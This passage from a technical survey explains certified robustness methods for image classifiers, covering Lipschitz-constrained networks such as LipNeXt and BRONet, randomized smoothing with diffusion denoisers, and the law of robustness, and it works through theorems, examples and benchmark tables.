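Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because making the small filter orthogonal does not make the whole operation orthogonal. The usual solution is to apply a Fourier transform, which splits an image into frequencies. At each frequency, the convolution multiplies the vector of channels by a small matrix specific to that frequency. The Fourier transform preserves length, so the convolution does too if all these matrices do. This method requires a forward and an inverse Fourier transform at every layer, as well as arithmetic with complex numbers.

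In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead started with orthogonal weights and changed the optimizer to keep them orthogonal. At each step, the optimizer removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. It turns what remains into a small matrix A, which again equals minus its own transpose, and multiplies W by exp(A). Cutting the series short causes much less error here because each step is a tiny rotation. In the two-by-two case, stopping after A²/2 stretches vectors by 1.6% when the angle is 0.6 but by only about one part in a billion when it is 0.01. LipNeXt uses three to five terms, depending on the size of the step, and the exact exponential for unusually large steps. Small errors still add up, so after each pass through the training data it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

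Nobody has found a way to do this for convolution filters, so LipNeXt has none. Its designers argue that little is lost, at least for filters that act within a single channel. Take a filter that adds a times each pixel in a row to b times its neighbour. The squared length of the output is

(a² + b²)‖x‖² + 2ab · S,

where S is the sum of the products of neighbouring pixels. S varies from image to image, so the filter can preserve the length of every image only if a or b is zero. Hu and colleagues state the general rule that a length-preserving filter has a single nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, and so merely shifts the image. As stated, the rule is too broad, since the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves lengths on a ring of four pixels. It does hold for filters no more than half as wide as the image, which covers the small filters in common use.

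LipNeXt shifts one-sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0%. This fell to 62.2% with no shifts, since the network could no longer compare neighbouring pixels, and to 79.0% with all the channels shifted.

### Activations and the absolute value

Orthogonal matrices alone give a linear function, so the network also needs activations between them. ReLU has a constant of 1, but it shrinks many of the distances that the matrices preserve. In the earlier two-layer network for the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each layer has a constant of √2. Dividing each layer by √2 brings both constants down to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2. Its slope is half of what the bound allows, so its certificates cover half the true distance.

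Anil and colleagues proved that no choice of weights solves this problem. A network's slope is a product of contributions from its layers, so when every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no layer can make up for slope lost in another. A ReLU that is off blocks its share of the slope. For the slope to stay at 1, every ReLU that affects the output must be on almost everywhere, which makes the network linear. The theorem covers all activations that act on one number at a time and never decrease, including the sigmoid and tanh. In their training experiments, tightly constrained ReLU networks kept most of their units on and so became nearly linear.

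The trouble comes from constraining each layer separately. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function when only the whole network, not each layer, must have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The unscaled network for |x| meets this condition. But computing the constant of a whole network is NP-hard, which is why designers constrain the layers instead.

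Anil and colleagues' remedy was an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the vector's length and doesn't reduce the slope. In the most common version, MaxMin, the groups are pairs. To compute the absolute value with MaxMin, the first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. MaxMin puts the larger value first, giving (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x| with its full slope. MaxMin is equivalent to rotating the channels, taking the absolute value of half of them and rotating back. LipNeXt's activation applies the absolute value directly to three-quarters of the channels.

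Anil and colleagues also proved that networks with GroupSort can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function. They adapted a classical theorem to show that a family of functions can approximate every such function on a bounded region as closely as we like if it meets two conditions. First, the family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two inputs and any pair of values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, some member must take those values. GroupSort networks can meet the first condition because sorting two values gives their maximum and minimum. Brau and colleagues caution that the result holds for ℓ∞ constraints on the layers and does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 constraints used in most certified networks. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) measures inputs in ℓ2 but constrains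 weights with a mixed norm, which is the largest single output that an input of length 1 can produce.

### What residual ReLU networks can represent

ReLU does work in a different kind of layer. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, which usually pushes its bound above 1. Some designs keep the bound at 1 by choosing the correction carefully:

x → x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖².

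Suppose W is a single row of length 1 and τ is 2. The layer leaves x unchanged when the ReLU is off and reflects x in a plane when it is on. This folds space along the plane, which never moves two points farther apart. With the row (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0, the layer maps a pair (x₁, x₂) to (max, min), so one residual ReLU layer can compute MaxMin.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. A 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces can be written as a maximum of minimums of linear functions, each with slope at most 1. Residual layers compute these maximums and minimums one pair at a time, so the network represents the function exactly. Functions of this kind can in turn approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

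The first theorem allows the network's first layer to stretch distances, as long as the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. For example, to compute |x| as the maximum of x and −x, the network first forms the pair (x, −x), which stretches lengths by √2. Existing implementations limit the first layer to a norm of 1, and the theorem does not show that these networks can still approximate everything. Murari and colleagues recommend leaving that layer unconstrained and penalising steep slopes during training, but then the network is no longer strictly guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz.

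The second theorem avoids the gap with a new design in which every layer obeys an explicit constraint. For an input of d numbers, the network needs only d + 3 values per layer. It uses d of them to keep a copy of the input, two to compare linear functions two at a time, and one to store the largest minimum so far. The whole network is 1-Lipschitz, although some of its layers are not.

Both theorems cover only networks with a single output, while a ten-class classifier has ten. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove only that suitable networks come close to the target, not that those networks are 1-Lipschitz. The theorems also do not bound how deep the network must be or show that training will find the right weights.

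ReLU and MaxMin networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and Leino (2023) explains in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that the number of pieces matters. The set of inputs these networks can just barely certify also has flat sides and sharp corners, whereas the points at a fixed distance from a corner of the decision boundary form a rounded surface. Suppose a classifier takes 100 numbers, uses the largest as its score, and outputs "no" if all of them are negative and "yes" otherwise. The score is 1-Lipschitz, so if every number is 0.1, the certified radius is 0.1. But an attacker would have to reduce all 100 numbers to change the output, which takes a perturbation of length 1. The certificate covers a tenth of the true distance, and this fraction shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

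A network can round off the corner with more linear pieces, but making its predictions easy to certify then takes capacity beyond what it needs to classify well. Leino suggests using curved activations instead. The certificate would be exact for a score equal to the signed distance to the boundary, so it isn't the source of the problem.

### Training for a large margin

A constant of 1 makes a certificate valid but not large, so training also has to widen the margins.

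Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Tsuzuku and colleagues subtracted an offset m from the correct class's score before this step, so that the network has to win by more than m to do well. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature t. With two classes, and with M for the correct class's lead over the other, the loss becomes

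t · log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

A typical offset is the margin needed to certify a radius of ε, m = √2 · L · ε, or about 0.20 for L = 1 and ε = 36/255. The temperature t controls how much the loss keeps falling as an image's margin M widens past that offset. At M = 0.3, widening the margin further reduces the loss by practically nothing if t is 0.01, but if t is 1, the loss still falls at nearly half its maximum rate. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures accordingly raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

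GloRo turns certification into a classification problem by adding a class for "not certified". The score of this class is the second-highest score among the original classes plus √2 · L · ε. Suppose the original scores are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2 and L is 1. At a radius ε of 36/255, the extra class scores 0.90, which is below the top score of 1.0, so the prediction is certified. At 72/255 it scores 1.10, which is above the top score, so the network abstains. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes trains the network to be both correct and certified. A later loss called EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, sets the offset separately for each rival class and each image, so training concentrates on the rival classes with close scores.

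Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network can provide only a limited total margin across its training images. In their experiments, no training image reached a margin above 2.0, even with a loss that rewarded margins more strongly. Their logit annealing loss therefore gives little weight to images that already have large margins. It multiplies the shifted cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset. This factor is 0.59 at p = 0.1, 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9.

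Logit annealing brings modest gains. On CIFAR-100, it raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, it raised certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 70.2% to 70.6% but lowered it at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%. It helped more on ImageNet, raising certified robust accuracy at 36/255 from 36.4% to 37.6%.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

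The table compares three designs on CIFAR-10. AOL, a 2022 design by Prach and Lampert, rescales the columns of an unconstrained matrix so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network of block reflectors. LipNeXt is the newest classifier design covered in Brau and colleagues' 2026 tutorial. Accuracies are percentages, and the last three columns give certified robust accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

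| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

At about the same size, LipNeXt is only slightly ahead of BRONet at the smallest radius, and its lead grows with the radius. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. AOL is still the best of the four at 108/255, though it misclassifies far more clean images. These networks were all trained without generated images. With generated images in its training data, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified robust accuracy at 36/255.

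The main weakness of Lipschitz networks was long their performance on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. The next table includes LiResNet, an earlier residual design from Fredrikson's group.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
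| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, so no single LipNeXt has both the 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. Much of the improvement over earlier work comes with a large increase in network size. A BRONet also trained on two million generated images reached 40.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, slightly more than a LipNeXt about twelve times as large trained without them.

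LipNeXt keeps improving with size, which earlier Lipschitz networks did not. When Hu and colleagues quadrupled the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt, using about sixteen times as many parameters, its certified robust accuracy at radius 1 on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 layers to 128 added less than one percentage point. They could train such large networks because orthogonal matrices and shifts run well in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, whereas BRONet's complex-number arithmetic needs higher precision. Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. This deserves a separate check, because Murray produced false certificates by exploiting rounding in 32-bit networks.

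BRONet's Lipschitz constant also depends partly on estimates. The network begins with one ordinary convolutional layer, or seven on ImageNet, and training only keeps the constants of these layers small. Lai and colleagues used ordinary convolutions there because they found that this flexibility improved accuracy.

The radius of 36/255 is small. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can alter each of the 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a brightness step. At larger radii, the certificates may miss many stable predictions. When Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a smaller BRONet, it kept 76.1% accuracy at 36/255, while its certified accuracy was 69.9%. At 108/255 the figures were 62.6% and 40.4%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures, so the uncertainty grows from 6 points to 22. Loose certificates of the kind Leino describes could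 explain part of the wider gap, but so could attacks that miss existing adversarial examples.

The networks' ℓ2 guarantees also give little assurance against the ℓ∞ attacks common elsewhere. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, twelve times the radius of 36/255. The larger BRONet kept only 21.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Networks trained specifically for ℓ∞ certificates have about 35% certified robust accuracy at the same limit, although their clean accuracy is only around 50%.

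### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

LipNeXt borrows much of its layout from transformers, the networks behind current language models and many vision models, but leaves out their central component, self-attention. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, where the weights depend on products between pairs of them. Since the input affects both the weights and the values being averaged, the output can change faster and faster as the numbers in the tokens grow.

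To see this, let each token be a single number, leave out the learned weights, and let the weight of one token in another's average be proportional to the exponential of their product. Take three tokens, s, R and −R. At s = 0 all three weights are equal, and the first token's new value is 0. If s increases slightly, the weight shifts from −R towards R, and the new value rises with a slope of

(1 + 2R²)/3.

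The slope is 67 for R = 10 and about 6,667 for R = 100. No constant L is large enough for every R, just as no constant bounds the slope of x² on the whole line. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant exists for real images, but it can be too large to certify anything useful.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant under any ℓp norm. They replaced the product of two tokens with minus their squared distance, which gives a finite constant, but the constant grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, replaces every part of the transformer that has no finite Lipschitz constant. It compares tokens only by the angle between them. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their spread. The division magnifies tiny differences when the spread is close to zero, so LipsFormer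 only subtracts the mean. Chiron and colleagues also remove the division from batch normalization, a similar operation in convolutional networks.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For now, they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to making training more stable than to certifying predictions.

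## Smoothing a classifier by averaging over noise

Lipschitz networks need special layers, and nobody has yet built a transformer from them that achieves competitive certificates. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, because it changes only how we use the network's outputs. We add random noise to many copies of an input, classify each copy and take the majority vote. Each class's share of the vote changes gradually as the input changes, even where the network's own output changes abruptly.

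Lecuyer and co-authors introduced this method as a provable defence called PixelDP and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. They proved its guarantee with inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's record can affect a published statistic, and the radii they obtained were smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

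### The algorithm

Call the original network the base classifier f. The noise ε is a list of independent random numbers, one per pixel value, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + ε) = c is largest.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, while the original classifier f stays as fragile as before. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A 224 × 224 color image from ImageNet has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, whereas the certified radii are mostly below 3.

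No one can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Their procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common answer as its guess at the winning class. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that class. A standard method for estimating proportions turns the count into a lower bound p on the true vote share, valid with 99.9% confidence. If p is above 1/2, the procedure returns the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p); otherwise it abstains.

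As in the bound for the concentric spheres, Φ⁻¹ turns a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 3.09 for 0.999. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". The lower bound is then about 0.897 and the certified radius about 0.63. With 900 of 1,000 copies labeled "cat", the observed share is still 0.9, but the lower bound drops to about 0.87 and the radius to about 0.55.

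### Why this is a Lipschitz method

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived the radius from a Lipschitz property. For any function h from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, however jagged, let ĥ(x) be the average of h over the noise around x. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This applies to a class when h is 1 wherever f gives that class and 0 elsewhere, which makes ĥ the class's vote share.

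The certificate follows as it did for Lipschitz networks. Let p_A be the winner's share and p_B the runner-up's. A perturbation δ lowers the winner's transformed share by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so the prediction cannot change within

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the transformed shares are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The procedure above assigns all the remaining votes to a single rival, which reduces the formula to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

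*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) expresses both this radius and the one for Lipschitz networks as a margin divided by a constant. The constant is 2/σ for smoothing and √2 · L for Lipschitz networks. The constants differ because 1/σ limits how fast each score can change separately, whereas L limits how fast the whole list of scores can change.

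The day-and-night classifier's label jumps at a brightness of 0.5. With noise of σ = 0.1, the share of "day" votes at brightness x is Φ((x − 0.5)/0.1), which rises gradually. Applying Φ⁻¹ turns that curve into the straight line 10(x − 0.5), whose slope is exactly 1/σ. At x = 0.8 the line's value is 3, so the certified radius is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that the certified radius equals the true distance for every two-class linear classifier, and that smoothing leaves such a classifier's predictions unchanged.

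A flat boundary is also the worst case, and this is the core of their proof. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the winning class a share p at x, we want the one that loses the most votes in the move. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, it is the classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its vote share falls to

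Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 can therefore reduce the share to 0.61 and no lower. To reduce it to one half, a perturbation must have a length of at least 0.64, the radius computed above.

Using the raw vote shares as scores, without the transform, would give smaller certificates. A raw share can change by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of distance, and it changes that fast only when the vote is nearly even. The raw bound assumes this maximum rate everywhere, although a nearly unanimous vote can change only slowly. As a result, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.50 instead of 0.64, and shares of 0.999 and 0.001 give 0.63 instead of 1.55.

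Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. A particular classifier may still be far more robust than its certificate shows. In one of their examples, inputs are points on a line, σ is 1, and f returns B within about 0.61 of zero and A everywhere else. A wins the vote at every point, so no perturbation changes the prediction. But at zero A gets only 54% of the votes, so the certified radius there is 0.1.

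### Training under noise, and denoising first

The theorem assumes nothing about f, but the radius is large only if f assigns the same label to nearly all the noisy copies. A network trained only on clean images often mislabels noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images, and in 2019 their best ImageNet classifiers reached 49% certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

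Salman and colleagues raised the first figure to 56% by adding adversarial training. They attacked the averaged classifier, estimating its slope from a few noisy copies of each input, and trained the base classifier on noisy versions of the resulting examples. Standard adversarial training of the base classifier alone gave noticeably worse certificates. Adversarial training only improves the base classifier's votes, and the proof still comes from the theorem.

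A later approach removes the noise before classifying. The denoiser and the classifier together form a new base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged, and the classifier can be one already trained on clean images. In 2022 Carlini and co-authors used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, which they learn by predicting the noise in images at many noise levels. For smoothing, one picks the step whose noise level matches σ and subtracts all the predicted noise at once. Repeated steps would take longer and let errors build up. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) adds that the extra steps also add randomness to the vote.

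Denoising in a single step leaves its own error. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoised picture equals the clean one plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. The classifier therefore receives pictures that differ from its training pictures, and the difference increases with σ. They searched for noise that the classifier handled especially badly after denoising, and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting pictures. The table gives certified robust accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at four ℓ2 radii.

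| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser and ready-made classifier | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Same, fine-tuned on the hardest noise | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The last three rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, whose classifier is a vision transformer with 87 million parameters. They tested 100 images with 10,000 noisy copies each. A share measured on 100 images has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so the order of those rows is less certain than their large lead over the 2019 results.

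### What the vote costs

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a class without certifying a radius requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

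Some recent work tries to avoid the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) propagates the noise through a linear approximation of the network and speeds up certification nearly tenfold. But a linear approximation can be inaccurate for a nonlinear network, so a radius computed this way is not a guarantee without a bound on the approximation error.

The guarantee also has a small chance of being false. At the usual setting, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius for a given image. Hu and colleagues argue that even this risk is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more copies. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the application, but the claim about copies seems overstated. In the earlier example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, lowering the permitted failure rate from one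 in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius by less than 1%, with no extra copies.

More copies are needed mainly for large radii. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the procedure can't rule out that a few in 100,000 would get a different one, so it never certifies a radius above about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ, so using ten times as many copies raises the largest possible radius by less than a fifth.

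Increasing σ raises this ceiling but destroys detail in the image. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 83% at σ = 0.12, 66% at σ = 0.5 and 47% at σ = 1. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. One has to choose σ in advance to suit the radius of interest, because a small σ cannot certify large radii and a large σ certifies fewer images at small radii.

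An attacker can also exploit the option to abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than the true robust radius cannot change the winner, but it can make the vote so close that the classifier often abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

### Why the method does not extend to ℓ∞

All the figures so far are for ℓ2 perturbations. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes each of d values by r has an ℓ2 length of r√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so the largest radius in the table, 3.0, allows changes of about two brightness steps per value. Covering the common budget of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, that radius requires a σ of at least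 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise much in a picture with that much noise.

Three groups found in 2020 that changing the shape of the noise could do little to improve certified radii for ℓ∞. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel value. For a wide class of such distributions, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2, which for ℓ∞ means 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives the same 1/√d limit for every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. Blum and colleagues proved a related result.

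These limits describe what happens as d grows with the noise per pixel held fixed. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks of pixels reduces a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate four times the σ, which gives four times the ℓ2 radius. But √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius is the same for both. Higher resolution therefore need not make ℓ∞ certificates worse, but it doesn't offer a way to improve them.

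The theorems leave one option open, which is to use more information than the vote share. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* describes an earlier algorithm that does this by computing many additional statistics of the base classifier, and reports that it is 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing.

### Using the base network's own Lipschitz constant

The standard certificate assumes the worst case, a base classifier that jumps at a flat boundary. If we know that the network's scores cannot jump, we can rule out this case and certify a larger radius. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) calculated how much larger in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. They average the network's class probabilities instead of its votes, since votes always jump, and assume that each probability has a Lipschitz constant L. The steepest change this allows is a ramp that rises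 from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/L.

In the paper's example, L = 4 and σ = 0.12. When a class has an average probability of one half, the ordinary theorem limits the slope of its transformed score to 1/σ, or 8.3. The paper's formula lowers that limit to 7.0, so the certificate grows by about 18% near an even split. The gain shrinks when the network is confident. It also shrinks when σ is large, because a ramp much narrower than the noise has almost the same effect as a jump.

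L is hard to find, so Delattre and colleagues estimated it by searching for steep slopes near each input, which can miss the steepest one. They use the resulting curves to explain why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates suggest. For a 110-layer ResNet trained with noise of σ = 0.5, the search gave about 19, while the product of layer constants was about ten billion. For LiResNet, the search gave 4.8 and the product was 6. A strict certificate therefore looks feasible for Lipschitz networks, though with L = 6 the gain near an even split would be only about 8%.

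The same paper also improves the statistics. The usual procedure abstains whenever the winning class has less than half the votes, although shares of 0.4 for the winner and 0.1 for the runner-up, with σ = 0.5, would justify a radius of 0.26. Using the runner-up's share requires bounding the shares of all the winner's possible rivals at once, and with 1,000 classes that means dividing the permitted failure rate by 1,000. Delattre and colleagues group the rarely chosen classes together, which typically leaves three to five groups on ImageNet. They also found that some earlier work divided the failure rate by only two, which does not give the stated confidence.

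### Smoothing compared with Lipschitz networks

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more than Lipschitz networks do. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the best smoothed classifier in the table certifies 64% with 79% clean accuracy, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% with 41.0% clean accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, well below the 74% that smoothing certifies at a radius three and a half times as large. Part of this lead comes from large pretrained models, which smoothing can use unchanged but Lipschitz networks cannot.

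The lead is smaller on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues certified 81% of images at a radius of 0.25, using pretraining and extra unlabelled images. The largest LipNeXt, trained with generated images, certifies 68.6% at a radius of 72/255 (about 0.28).

Lipschitz networks certify a prediction in the same single pass that produces it, while smoothing needs thousands of passes for each new input. Their certificate is also certain, provided that the bound on L is valid and the check allows for rounding, whereas smoothing's is only probabilistic because it relies on sampling. Brau and colleagues consider the computation and the probabilistic guarantee serious obstacles to using smoothing in practice. Thousands of passes take too long for a car's camera, which has to classify each frame within milliseconds, but for a medical scan that a doctor will read the next day, a much larger radius is worth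 two minutes of computing.

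## How large a smooth predictor must be

The largest LipNeXt has two billion parameters, and its certified accuracy was still improving with size. Theory offers one reason smooth predictors might need to be so large. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a predictor that fits noisy training labels closely must have either a great many parameters or a large Lipschitz constant.

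Solving n equations usually takes n unknowns, so we might expect a model with about n parameters to fit n training examples. Under the law of robustness, fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the inputs.

### What the law states

Each of the n training inputs x has d dimensions, scaled so that its typical length is about 1, and each label y is a number between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, meaning the input does not fully determine the label, and σ² is the label's average variance given the input. No predictor can have an expected squared error below σ² on new examples, since the best it can do is predict the average label for each input.

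On the training examples, a predictor f can do better by memorising some of the noise. It fits the sample below the noise level if

(1/n) · Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ σ² − ε

for some positive ε. Interpolation, in the sense of fitting every label exactly, is the case ε = σ². Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability over the sample, every predictor with p parameters that fits this well has

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

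up to constant and logarithmic factors.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If the images vary in only about 50 dimensions, and we ignore the factor ε/σ for now, a Lipschitz constant of order 1 requires 60,000 × 50, or 3 million, parameters. A model with only 60,000 parameters must have a constant of about √50, or 7. Halving the constant takes four times as many parameters.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is strict on this scale, because the score then needs a distance of at least 2 to go from −1 to 1, which is about the diameter of the whole dataset.

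### Noise, concentration and bounded weights

Each assumption rules out an easy exception to the law. Without label noise, a small smooth function might fit the labels exactly. For example, if the label is the first coordinate of x, the function f(x) = x₁ fits any number of examples with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and at most d parameters.

The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that Lipschitz functions are nearly constant on most of the probability mass. Bubeck and Sellke require that a function with Lipschitz constant L differ from its average by t or more with probability at most

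2 · exp(−dt² / (2cL²)),

where c is a constant of the distribution. Gaussian distributions, spheres and cubes all qualify. So do mixtures of such distributions, perhaps one for each class, if there are far fewer components than examples. The inputs may also lie on a curved surface inside the space of all images. If the surface has enough positive curvature, its own dimension replaces the number of pixels in the formula, which is the justification for using 50 instead of 784.

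The third condition is that the parameters have bounded size and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly. Without this condition, one parameter could replace billions by selecting from a list of smooth functions long enough to approximate all of them. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that works this way. Its one parameter selects among 2^(2^d) functions, each with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2) at most. For up to 2^d/100 random labels, one of these functions almost always fits at least three-quarters of them. If the law applied to this network, the constant would have to grow exponentially with d.

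Ordinary networks meet the condition because the size of the weights enters the bound only through a logarithm. With D layers, the bound can weaken to √(nd/(Dp)), but this loss mostly disappears when the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate, as designers of Lipschitz networks ensure. A weight that a convolution reuses at a thousand positions counts as one parameter. The bound still applies if a network is compressed after training. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s replaces p in the formula, apart from a logarithm of p, so one cannot train a huge smooth network and then distil it into a small one that fits the same noise equally smoothly.

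### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

The proof starts from a single function, fixed before anyone has seen the data. Let the labels be fair coin flips, +1 or −1, and let f have Lipschitz constant L. Suppose the average of f is zero or less. To fit a label of +1, f must be at least 1 above its average at that input, and by isoperimetry this has probability at most 2 · exp(−d/(2cL²)). If the average is positive, the labels of −1 are the difficult ones. About half the labels are difficult either way, and the inputs are independent, so the probability that f fits all of them is at most about

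exp(−nd/L²),

if we ignore constants in the exponent.

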